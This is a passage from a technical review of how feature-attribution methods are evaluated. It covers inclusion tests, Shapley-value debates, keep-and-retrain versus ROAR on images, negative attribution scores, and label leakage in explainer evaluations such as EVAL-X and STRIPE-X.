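One can search directly for the ranking with the best (lowest) score instead of starting from marginal contributions. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, did this with beam search, which builds rankings one feature at a time and keeps the B best partial rankings at each step. With B = 1, this is greedy selection. In the product example above, B = 2 is enough to find the best order, because the search keeps X1 or X2 as well as X3 after the first step.

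The experiment used a classifier that decides whether a film review is positive. The experiment's target was comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, each averaged over the number of words kept or removed.

| Method | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, B = 100 | 0.020 | 0.740 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.033 | 0.682 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.034 | 0.612 | 0.578 |
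| Random order | 0.212 | 0.218 | 0.006 |

Greedy selection scored 0.697, so it lost little by not looking ahead, and it was more than ten times faster than LIME. Short film reviews probably don't contain many pairs of words that are decisive together but useless individually.

The search could be exploiting quirks of the score. Zhou and Shah checked for this with four other measures, and the results were mixed but mostly good. For example, with the search's ranking, removing 25 percent of the words was enough to change the classifier's decision, compared with 28 percent for LIME. But these measures also work by removing words, so they could have the same faults as the score.

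For a more independent check, they replaced the labels with random ones, edited the reviews so that certain words revealed the new label, and trained a model on the result. They then looked for those words at the top of each ranking. Across six versions of this test, the search won one, tied for first in two, and came behind at least one other method in three, although it had clearly beaten every other method on the original score. Optimising for the score therefore didn't ruin the rankings, but the search lost most of its advantage when the test changed.

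Zhou and Shah recommend using the search, and argue that researchers should judge explanations by whether they help people with useful tasks, such as finding a fault in a model. Readers of a published inclusion test can check whether the winning method used the same score to choose its ranking. If it did, a direct search is the natural method to compare it with.

### The case for and against Shapley values as a selection tool

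The argument for Shapley values rests on four conditions, or axioms. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains them for a setting in which the features share credit for a model's goodness of fit:

- Null player: a feature that never improves the fit gets zero.
- Symmetry: features that contribute equally get equal scores.
- Linearity: scores computed on two datasets add up to the scores for both together.
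- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one set of scores meets all four conditions. These conditions are useful to someone who divides an estimate among its causes or compares scores across houses. WeightedSHAP gives up efficiency. Any fixed set of weights still meets the other three conditions, but choosing new weights for each case generally breaks linearity as well. A score of 30 may then be a leave-one-out effect for one house and an average over small sets for the next, so adding or averaging the two scores makes little sense.

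Critics object that the Shapley axioms don't address how to choose a small set of features. *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) uses simple counterexamples to argue that the axioms can work against that goal. Symmetry, for example, requires two identical features to get the same score, even though a short list needs only one of them. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions the axioms more broadly, asking why a feature's importance should depend on every smaller model one could have built, and why importance should add up when features interact. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) adds that the Shapley value is unique only if one accepts every axiom.

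There is also no set of axioms that settles which features to select. Covert and colleagues looked for counterparts to the Shapley axioms for methods that choose a best set of features. They found versions of symmetry and the null player condition, but nothing like efficiency or linearity, and the conditions they found weren't enough to single out one method.

#### Taking the minimum instead of the average

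Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, use a chain of causes to show the problem. X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the label, with random noise of variance 1 added at each step. Once X3 is known, X1 and X2 add no information about the label, but their Shapley values are still positive because each helps predict the label when X3 is missing.

| Feature | Shapley value | Smallest contribution in any order |
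|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| X2 | 0.83 | 0 |
| X3 | 1.83 | 1 |

Their method scores each feature by its smallest contribution, so a feature that is redundant in even one context gets zero. In simulations with 20 features, the sets it selected in two runs overlapped by 78 to 98 percent on average, compared with 67 to 74 percent for a leave-one-out method. Running the leave-one-out method on many subsamples made its selections about as stable, but took longer.

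The Shapley order in the chain is 3, 2, 1, which is the best possible order for an inclusion test. But a user who reads the scores directly and keeps every feature with a positive score will keep all three. With this kind of redundancy, the inclusion test corrects the mistake, because its curve reaches its lowest value at k = 1 and stays flat, which shows that one feature is enough.

The minimum also has a serious weakness. Zheng and Raskutti assume that a feature which adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. The product example violates this assumption because X1 adds nothing alone but removes most of the error once X2 is included. The smallest contribution of X1 is therefore zero, as is that of X2. Their method would discard both and keep only X3, which leaves an error of 1.00, whereas keeping X1 and X2 would leave 0.25. Their simulations did include interactions,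 but in many of them the two features were correlated or also had separate effects, so each feature was informative alone.

### What the score leaves out

An inclusion test uses only the order of the features. Scores of 40, 30 and 25 for three features give the same curve as scores of 90, 3 and 2, although the second set attributes nearly everything to one feature.

Sorting features by the magnitude of their attributions also discards the sign. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because of their debts. An attribution that counts the debts against the applicant can have the same inclusion curve as one that counts them in the applicant's favour.

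Some tests do use the sizes. You and colleagues compare the sum of the scores in a set with the change in output when only that set is present, and add up the gaps over all sets. For a product of two features that both equal 1, with missing features set to 0, the output is 0 with either feature and 1 with both. If the scores are a and b, the total gap is

$$|a|+|b|+|1-a-b|\;\ge\;1$$

so no pair of scores describes this model accurately. Giving one score of 1 to the pair as a group reduces the gap to zero. They prove a similar limit for sums of two larger products and calculate that it grows exponentially with the number of features, though some of that growth must come from adding up over sets whose number also grows exponentially. An inclusion test can give the best possible result for such a model even though every individual score is misleading.

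At a single k, the order of features within the retained set doesn't affect the score. If a bank tests only the top four reasons for a refusal, the result is the same whether the main reason comes first or fourth. The area under the whole curve does depend on the order, mostly at the top, because the first feature is in all d retained sets and the last is in only one.

#### Causes and stand-ins

The test also favours the features that predict best, regardless of what causes what. In the chain above, raising X1 by one unit raises the label by one unit on average, just as raising X3 does. But the best ranking puts X1 last because X3 already contains its influence, so the ranking would mislead someone looking for the earliest point at which to intervene.

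A feature can rank first even when it is a consequence of the outcome. Insulin use predicts diabetes very well, so a retained set that contains it will have a low error, but stopping the insulin wouldn't cure the diabetes. Zheng and Raskutti rule out such features by assumption. An ordinary inclusion test doesn't, so the person running it has to know which features are consequences of the outcome.

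#### A few large errors can decide the result

The choice between squared and absolute error also matters in the product example. At k = 1, keeping X3 gives an error of 1 in every case, while keeping X1 gives an error of 1.5 in half the cases and 0.5 in the other half. The average absolute error is 1 either way, but the average squared error is 1.00 for X3 and 1.25 for X1. All three features tie on absolute error, so greedy selection made its bad first choice, X3, because the errors were squared.

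The effect is larger when a few cases are unusual. Suppose that a test set has 99 ordinary houses and one mansion, and that two rankings give these errors:

| Ranking | Error on each ordinary house | Error on the mansion | Mean squared error (millions of dollars squared) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | $500,000 | 2,896 | $24,800 |
| B | $30,000 | $400,000 | 2,491 | $33,700 |

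B has the lower mean squared error although it does worse on 99 of the 100 houses. The mansion accounts for 86 percent of A's total squared error. B might be the right choice for an insurer that could lose a lot of money on one mansion, but the owners of the other 99 houses would get better explanations from A.

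## Keep-and-retrain on images: does it tell good attributions from bad?

On images, testers who want an inclusion test with refitting usually run keep-and-retrain. Hooker and colleagues ran it on a large scale in 2019 and judged it much less useful than ROAR, its deletion counterpart. In 2025 another group argued nearly the opposite. The protocol has five steps:

1. Train a network on the full images and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
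2. In each image, keep the top-ranked share of the pixels, say 10 percent, and fill the rest with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over several training runs.
5. Repeat with a random ranking and compare.

This test uses accuracy instead of squared error, so higher is better. Accuracy is coarser because it doesn't change when the correct class's probability falls, as long as that class still ranks first. The score depends on the true labels and a newly trained network, so it is closer to Inclusion MSE with refitting than to prediction recovery error. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, adds that retraining tests measure how informative a method's chosen features are on average. They don't directly check the explanation of any one image.

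ROAR changes only step 2, by filling in the top-ranked pixels instead of keeping them. When it fills in the top 90 percent, the new network trains on the 10 percent of pixels with the lowest scores, whereas keep-and-retrain at 10 percent uses those with the highest. Both networks get the same number of pixels, so their accuracies are directly comparable.

### The 2019 verdict

Hooker and colleagues ran both tests on their 18 attribution methods, using ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). They tried five fractions of the pixels in each case, which made 540 altered datasets, and trained five networks on each dataset.

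Most of their methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank reference image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its values in the two images. SmoothGrad averages the attributions of several noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares and VarGrad takes their variance, so neither can give a negative score.

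These are some of the Birdsnap accuracies, in percent. With unaltered photographs, the network reached 66.65.

| Method | Top 10% of pixels (keep-and-retrain, higher is better) | Bottom 10% of pixels (ROAR, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients | 65.36 | 64.54 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on Integrated Gradients | 55.89 | 14.93 |
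| VarGrad on guided backpropagation (a gradient variant) | 47.76 | 5.20 |

Hooker and colleagues called keep-and-retrain "a poor discriminator between estimators" because the methods' accuracies were close. They attributed this to finding some pixels worth keeping being easier than finding the pixels whose removal lowers accuracy the most.

Photographs are so redundant that a network retrained on ImageNet with only a random tenth of the pixels loses just 13 points of accuracy. Keeping the top-ranked pixels can therefore improve on random by at most 13 points, whereas deleting them can lower accuracy by more than 60.

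A narrow range of accuracies is a problem only if chance differences between training runs are large enough to hide the differences between methods. At 10 percent of pixels, the attribution methods' accuracies on Birdsnap run from 47.76 to 65.36 percent, and the highest variance across runs that Hooker and colleagues report on Birdsnap is 0.12 percent. Keep-and-retrain can therefore separate many of these methods. It separates them less well at 90 percent of pixels, where their accuracies all fall between 60 and 67 percent.

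A bigger difficulty is that the two tests rank methods in nearly opposite orders on Birdsnap, with a rank correlation of −0.90 at these settings across the 12 attribution methods with published accuracies. On ImageNet, VarGrad applied to the plain gradient had the best ROAR result, at 10.41 percent accuracy, but keeping only its top tenth of pixels gave 53.38 percent, 10 points below keeping a random tenth.

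Redundancy between pixels could explain much of this without either test being flawed. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while other methods removed more scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so compact selections tend to do well on deletion and badly on inclusion.

### Pixels with negative scores

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues blame ROAR in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2025; also at the AI conference AAAI in 2026). They note that many attributions give some pixels negative scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the negative pixels stay in the image longest. These pixels may be on the object itself and carry a lot of information about the label.

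Handwritten digits illustrate their argument. Suppose a slanted stroke appears in 80 of 100 images of a 1 and in 40 of 100 images of a 7. The stroke is stronger evidence for a 1, so it gets a positive score in the 1s and a negative score in the 7s. Before any features are removed, an image with the stroke has a one-in-three chance of being a 7. ROAR then removes the stroke from the 1s but leaves it in the 7s, so every image that still has the stroke is a 7. The new network can learn this rule, which raises its accuracy and makes the attribution look bad. Cai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a shared feature always becomes more informative about the class in which its score is negative.

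They also show that a correct attribution can give negative scores to pixels on the object. Most classifiers turn raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a patch of fur raises the raw score for "cat" by 1 and for "dog" by 3, and the two classes start with equal raw scores, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.50 to 0.12, so the fur gets a negative score for "cat".

Cai and colleagues then apply this to the 2019 comparison. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have no negative scores, so ROAR removed their most relevant pixels regardless of sign. For the other methods, ROAR left the negative pixels in place. They think mixing the two groups made ROAR look better at telling methods apart than it is.

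The 2019 figures partly support them. This table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest Birdsnap accuracy at 10 percent of pixels:

| Methods compared | ROAR | Keep-and-retrain |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 59.8 | 17.6 |
| Six with signed scores | 17.3 | 12.5 |
| Six with unsigned scores | 11.2 | 8.1 |

Most of ROAR's wide range on Birdsnap came from the gap between the two groups. On Food 101, though, the unsigned methods still spanned 19.5 points under ROAR, compared with 7.2 under keep-and-retrain.

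#### How much the sign explains

Hooker and colleagues had already tried removing the sign by squaring the scores of the three basic methods, which gives the same order as sorting by magnitude. Those methods went from worse than random on ROAR to slightly better. Cai and colleagues report a similar result for Integrated Gradients. In one example, removing features by magnitude left accuracy 6 points lower than removing them at random. So negative scores can explain why sound methods look worse than random, but they don't explain why SmoothGrad-Squared on the plain gradient fell 52 points below random on ImageNet.

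*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* offers another explanation for the conflict: a visible pattern of filled pixels can reveal the class. The paper compared eight methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by keeping and by removing the top-ranked pixels. With retraining and a fixed fill colour, the rank correlation between the two tests was −0.01. It rose to 0.61 when the fill was a noisy average of the neighbouring pixels, and SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients went from worst to best of the four Integrated Gradients variants on the removal test. Pixels with negative attributions can survive removal with either fill, so the higher correlation suggests that the sign isn't the main cause of the conflict.

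The stroke example is also a problem for keep-and-retrain, which keeps the stroke in the 1s, where its score is positive, and tends to drop it from the 7s, where its score is negative. Every image that still has the stroke is then a 1, whereas a third of the images with the stroke were 7s before. The new network again gains accuracy from which pixels were kept, but now this makes the attribution look good. Switching from ROAR to keep-and-retrain may therefore reverse the bias without removing it. On Birdsnap, the top five methods under keep-and-retrain all have signed scores, which is consistent with this bias but could have other explanations.

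### The 2025 experiments

Cai and colleagues compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and STL10 (somewhat larger photographs). They removed 90 percent of the pixels and averaged the accuracy over five training runs. In the table, the figure after ± is the standard deviation.

| Collection | Method | Keep-and-retrain (higher is better) | ROAR (lower is better) |
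|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random | 78.62 ± 0.29 | 78.62 ± 0.29 |
| | Gradient | 94.38 ± 0.14 | 88.93 ± 0.26 |
| | SmoothGrad | 97.34 ± 0.17 | 89.30 ± 0.64 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 98.99 ± 0.04 | 97.02 ± 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 63.34 ± 1.79 | 63.34 ± 1.79 |
| | Gradient | 72.58 ± 0.69 | 74.05 ± 0.72 |
| | SmoothGrad | 83.45 ± 0.59 | 84.16 ± 0.72 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 83.86 ± 1.10 | 79.54 ± 1.58 |
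| STL10 | Random | 60.19 ± 0.83 | 60.19 ± 0.83 |
| | Gradient | 60.42 ± 0.63 | 62.16 ± 0.93 |
| | SmoothGrad | 62.71 ± 0.26 | 65.85 ± 0.25 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 71.99 ± 0.21 | 60.66 ± 0.24 |

Under ROAR, no method beats random attributions on any dataset, which reproduces the 2019 result for methods of this kind. Integrated Gradients is the best of the three on STL10 and the worst on MNIST. Keep-and-retrain ranks the methods in the same order every time, and Cai and colleagues conclude that it discriminates well.

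That assessment is slightly too favourable. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients differ by only 0.41 points, well within the variation between runs, and on STL10 the plain gradient is no better than random. The other gaps between methods next to each other in the ranking are clear.

Comparing the two columns shows that a method can beat the random baseline without ranking pixels well. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad's top tenth of pixels beats a random tenth by 20 points, but its bottom tenth does just as well. On STL10, its bottom tenth beats its top tenth by 3 points. SmoothGrad may be finding the object in these photographs, but its signed ranking doesn't put the more useful pixels at the top. Cai and colleagues suggest reading the tests together in this way, and expect a good method's top pixels to beat its bottom ones. Only Integrated Gradients passes on all three collections.

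### Fine-tuning only the last layer

Cai and colleagues propose reducing the computation keep-and-retrain needs by starting from the network being explained and training it a little further on the altered images. The version that needs the least computation trains only the classification head, the final layer that turns the network's internal features into class scores. Using a tenth of the images for a tenth of the usual number of passes cuts the training computation about 100-fold.

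The reduction in training depends on how long the original training took. Training the head took 10 passes in the small experiments, while full training took 30 on MNIST, 80 on CIFAR-10 and 300 on STL10. Because the head was also trained on fewer images, the total reduction was about 30-fold, 80-fold and 300-fold, respectively.

Freezing the other layers also keeps the test closer to the model that the attribution describes, but much of the distribution shift returns. On CIFAR-10, keeping a random tenth of the pixels gives 63.34 percent accuracy after full retraining and only 19.12 percent after training just the head. This version does separate SmoothGrad, at 23.89 percent, from Integrated Gradients, at 31.57 percent, but some of that gap could arise because one method's selected pixels produce images closer to those the frozen layers were trained on.

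#### Integrated Gradients fails on one network

The faster test needs less computation, which made it practical for Cai and colleagues to compare six methods on ImageNet. They used two existing networks, the convolutional network ResNet50 and the transformer SwinT. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, after training the head with only the top-ranked tenth of the pixels kept.

| Method | ResNet50 | SwinT |
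|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.98 | 8.01 |
| Gradient | 13.06 | 7.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 18.08 | 27.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 24.74 | 9.92 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 35.61 | 42.92 |

Integrated Gradients does well on ResNet50 but is barely better than random on SwinT. Cai and colleagues also measured the area between the curve for keeping the most relevant pixels and the curve for removing them. For Integrated Gradients, this area fell from 21.50 on ResNet50 to 3.31 on SwinT. For the smoothed version, which adds noise to the images along the path, it stayed at about 30.

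One of the two causes they suggest is that the network's output may barely change over most of the path, so most of the averaged gradients carry little information. In support, they point out that a method using a single gradient, taken at the real image, performed about as well on SwinT.

The other possible cause is that effects cancel along the path. For example, the function (x₁ − x₂)² stays at 0 along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) because the two inputs are always equal, so both get a score of 0. Yet setting either one back to 0 on its own would raise the output to 1. Adding noise moves the points off the line, which brings such effects back into the average.

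### Judging the test by the expected answer

Before giving their results, Cai and colleagues say they expect Integrated Gradients to rank first, then SmoothGrad, then the plain gradient. They count it in keep-and-retrain's favour that it produces this order, and they treat ROAR's different order as distortion. This reasoning is circular unless the theory behind the expected order is right about which method finds the most useful pixels, which is what the test was meant to find out.

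On SwinT, their own test put SmoothGrad well ahead of Integrated Gradients. This time they blamed the attribution method, not the test. They may well be right, since smoothing fixed the problem and their example images show Integrated Gradients giving high scores to uninformative areas. But if Integrated Gradients can fail on SwinT, its poor ROAR result on MNIST could also reflect a real failure.

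One theoretical attraction of Integrated Gradients is that its scores add up to the change in the model's output. As with Shapley values, we can't tell from this whether the top-ranked pixels predict well together.

The design helped Integrated Gradients as well. Cai and colleagues filled the removed pixels with the same reference values that the method uses for missing features. They argue that an attribution computed against one reference makes little sense when pixels are removed in another way. That is a fair point about interpreting the scores, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad don't use a reference, so the test matched the assumptions of only one of the three methods.

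Part of their case doesn't depend on the expected order. The argument about negative scores holds whichever method is best, and the comparison of top and bottom pixels favours Integrated Gradients without relying on theory. The stronger claim that keep-and-retrain ranks methods correctly remains unsupported.

Later work hasn't resolved this. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey count ROAR and keep-and-retrain among the more defensible faithfulness tests because they control for distribution shift. But their literature search ended in April 2025, before Cai and colleagues published, and they don't discuss the sign problem. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) had already proposed comparing methods across several test settings instead of relying on one.

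### Checking against a known answer

A way out of the circle is to build data for which the researchers know where the useful pixels are. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, did this for the plain gradient. They first retrained networks on the top-ranked and the bottom-ranked pixels of ordinary image collections and took the difference:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{top }k)-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom }k)$$

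The difference is zero on average for a random ranking, and a negative value means the ranking is worse than random. Pixels were ranked by the size of the gradient, so negative scores couldn't distort the result. Even so, when less than 40 percent of the pixels were kept, the difference was negative for standard networks on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet. It was positive for a simpler network on photographs of house numbers, so the gradient doesn't fail in every case.

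They then made images with two halves, one containing a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other a meaningless square pattern. The digit was at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest. The networks classified 99.99 percent of the test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so the networks were using the digit. Yet the gradients highlighted both halves. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that the gradient for one image also marks places where useful pixels appear in other images.

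This is good evidence that the plain gradient's poor retraining scores on photographs reflect a real weakness and aren't explained by the sign problem alone. It also supports Cai and colleagues' expectation that the plain gradient would rank last. It doesn't settle whether SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients ranks higher.

Another way to check a test is to damage an attribution on purpose and see whether the test gives it a lower score. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) compares established methods with degraded versions of themselves, so the right order is known in advance. Its test fine-tunes the network on randomly masked inputs, so the masks used in training don't depend on any attribution. The paper reports that this test recovered the known order much better than earlier tests did. Running keep-and-retrain on such degraded versions would be especially useful, because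 noise that scatters the retained pixels could raise the score. If a test scores a damaged ranking higher than the original, it can't be trusted to choose between SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

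## When the choice of retained features gives away the answer

As the stroke example showed, a retrained network can learn from the positions of the kept pixels as well as their values. If the positions alone reveal the class, a problem researchers call label leakage, even a useless ranking can get a perfect score.

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, all with a black border. An attribution method ranks a border pixel on the left highest for every cat and a border pixel on the right highest for every dog. Both pixels are always black, so their values don't depend on the animal. Keep-and-retrain at k = 1 turns every cat into a grey image with a black dot on the left and every dog into one with a dot on the right. The new network learns to classify images by the position of the dot and gets every test image right. With cats labelled 0 and dogs labelled 1, the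 Inclusion MSE is 0. The best prediction from the values of the two border pixels alone is 0.5 for every image, which gives an MSE of 0.25.

Nothing in the original network's training links a dot on the left with cats. Retraining creates the link because the same method chose the pixels in the training and test images. A global ranking keeps the same pixels in every image, so their positions can't reveal the label.

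### How much of the score comes from the mask

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* separates the two sources of information. Let C be the class, M the mask (the record of which pixels were kept) and x′ the image after filling. I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

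The left side is what a retrained network can learn about the class. The tester wants to measure I(C; x′ | M), which is what the pixel values add once the mask is known. I(C; M) is the information about the class in the mask alone, and I(C; M | x′) is what the mask adds once the filled image is known. In the example, the network learns 1 bit, all of it from the mask. The subtracted term, I(C; M | x′), is zero because the fill colour shows exactly where the mask is.

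The paper measured mask information on CIFAR-10 by training a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 85 percent for a network trained on the full images.

The method could therefore get a high keep-and-retrain score almost regardless of what the retained pixels contain. That doesn't prove the attribution is bad, because a good attribution may also trace an outline that is recognizable as a horse. The noisy fill described earlier makes the mask harder to see, though *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this only works for images.

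### Explainers that learn a code

Some methods learn to leak the label, though they weren't designed to. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues studied L2X and INVASE, which train two networks together. A selector picks a few features for each case, and a predictor uses them to predict the label. The easiest way to do well is for the selector to predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of features. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the features fully determine the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, INVASE's best solution keeps at most one feature per case. Handwritten digit images easily meet the second condition, with 784 pixels and ten classes.

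Their test for this, EVAL-X, is a surrogate trained on the true labels, with each feature hidden at random with probability one half. Because the masks are random, it can't learn the selector's code. They also built REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random masks too, and BASE-X, a similar method that trains both networks together. The table gives percent accuracy on handwritten digits. A model using every pixel reached 97.8%.

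| Method | Method's own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X suggests that joint training causes most of the problem. In recognising an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X fell from 75.0 to 54.0 percent, close to guessing. When two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 of these X-rays, REAL-X averaged 1.08 and L2X came last with 3.57.

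The 11.4 percent figure isn't a reliable estimate of how much information one pixel carries, because EVAL-X learns from coin-toss masks, which almost never leave so few features. The conclusion still holds, since one pixel's brightness couldn't distinguish ten digits with 96 percent accuracy.

### Leakage in squared error

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give an example in which the label is a number. Two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum. The selector keeps at most one feature:

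| x1, x2 | Label | Retained | Best prediction from the retained value | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | x1 = 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | x2 = 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | x2 = 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | Nothing | 1 | 1.00 |

All four masked inputs are different, so a retrained model can learn the label for each and get an error of 0. Predicting from the retained values alone gives an average error of 0.44, worse than the 0.25 from always keeping x1.

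Oosterhuis and colleagues then tested L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, on a regression problem with ten yes-or-no features. For each average number of retained features, they calculated the lowest mean squared error a method could reach without leakage. All four methods had errors below this limit. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten.

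They also prove that a selection has no leakage, about either the label or the dropped features, only if the chance of keeping a set depends on nothing but the values in that set. This condition is very strict. Suppose floor area ranks first for one house and garden size ranks first for another. If features can combine freely, a third house could have the first one's floor area and the second one's garden size. Under the condition, both features would have to rank first for the third house, which is impossible.

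At k = 1, any ranking whose top feature varies from case to case leaks some information, including rankings by ordinary local Shapley values. Testers therefore can't avoid leakage just by choosing a well-regarded attribution method. They need a way of predicting that doesn't use the leaked information.

### What a surrogate can miss

Even a surrogate trained on random masks can give a good score to a selection that omits an important feature. For patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting death. An explanation that shows only the scan leaves out the troponin result, which is the reason the scan mattered.

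Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, analyse a simple version. Features a, b and c are fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label equals a 90 percent of the time, and if c = 0, it equals b 90 percent of the time. We can work out the mean squared error for three ways of choosing features:

| Retained features | Model retrained on the masks | Surrogate |
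|---|---|---|
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Always a | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| c as well as a or b | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In the first row, the retrained model does as well as it would with all three features, because the choice between a and b reveals c. The surrogate has no information about c, so it predicts 0.7 when the retained value is 1 and 0.3 when it is 0. Leaving out c worsens the score under the surrogate, but the leaky choice still scores much better than always keeping a.

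Puli and colleagues prove a similar result for log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A perfect score is zero, and giving each of two classes a probability of one half scores −0.69. The selection with the best EVAL-X score never leaks when the number of features is unlimited, but a leaky selection can score best when the number is limited.

Under the definition used for the STRIPE-X score, a selection encodes the label if knowing which features the method chose changes the probability of the label, even when the values of those features are already known. STRIPE-X takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts 20 times an estimate of this extra information. On images that combined coloured patches with cats and dogs, a leaky choice scored better on EVAL-X (−0.41) than a fixed patch (−0.61). On STRIPE-X, the leaky choice fell to −0.87 and the fixed patch's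 score did not change. REAL-X made the same leaky choice on these images, so training on random masks had not prevented the problem.

Llama 3, a language model, was also asked to judge short film reviews and pick out every word its answer depended on. Some reviews ended by telling the reader to swap two adjectives. In over 70 percent of cases, the model picked the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which one was right. STRIPE-X scored its selections at −2.78, far below the score for a coin toss. However, the extra information has to be estimated with another trained model, and multiplying the estimate by 20 also magnifies that model's errors.

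In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues used only a model's predicted class for each film review to choose which words to keep, selecting those most typical of that class in the training data. EVAL-X still classified 83.7 percent of reviews correctly from ten words and 92.4 percent from 100, compared with 92.5 percent for the model itself. Words like "superb" do predict a good review, so the high score is a fair measure of what the words reveal, but it isn't evidence that the model relied on them.

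### Rankings that use the true label

Most attribution methods for classifiers explain one class at a time, so the tester has to choose a class for each case. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues show that choosing the true label can inflate the inclusion score, even with a perfect surrogate. Their score is the area under the inclusion curve in log-likelihood:

$$\mathrm{iAUC}=\mathbb{E}_{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\left[\log q\big(Y\mid X_{S_n}\big)\right]$$

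Here S_n is the top n percent of features, n is drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, and q is the surrogate. A higher score is better. This score isn't the iAUC that *OrdShap* reports.

They give the example of a hospital note that reads "denies chest pain". The patient has a 55 percent chance of being readmitted, but without the word "denies" the chance appears to be 80 percent. Suppose that many patients have notes like this, and 55 percent of them return. The scores are then:

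| Treatment of "denies" | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | Mean squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept for everyone | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| Dropped for everyone | −0.85 | 0.31 |
| Dropped only for patients who return | −0.48 | 0.16 |

The last row shows what can happen when the method explains the true label. "Denies" counts against readmission, so it ranks low for patients who return and high for those who don't. The retained words then support the right answer in both groups, and the model scores better with them than with the whole note. The paper's first lemma is that this can happen.

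The second lemma shows that, on average, the retained features can't predict the label better than the full set if the ranking is computed from the features alone, because processing the features can't add information about the label. The same holds for squared error, since a prediction from the retained set then depends only on the features and can't be better than the best prediction from all of them. This is also true after retraining, so in the cat and dog example, a model retrained on the leaky pixels can do no better than the best prediction from the full images, though it can do equally well.

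Explaining the predicted class meets this condition because the prediction is computed from the features. But by the third lemma, the retained features can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is. The model predicts readmission for all these patients, so "denies" ranks low for everyone, as in the middle row. A doctor who reads only the highlighted words would then see a risk of 80 percent instead of 55. The inclusion score penalises this overconfidence.

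#### The best ranking preserves every probability

For a case with features x, the expected log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(Y\mid x_S)\mid x\right]=-H(Y\mid x)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Y\mid x)\,\|\,q(Y\mid x_S)\big)$$

H(Y | x) is the uncertainty that remains when all the features are known, and it is the same for every ranking. The best ranking that doesn't use the label therefore minimizes the average divergence over cases and values of n. It must preserve the probabilities of all the classes, not just raise the probability of the predicted one. In the hospital example, changing the probability from 55 to 80 percent gives a divergence of 0.16. With squared error, the squared gap between the two predictions replaces the divergence, as in the earlier formula for Inclusion MSE.

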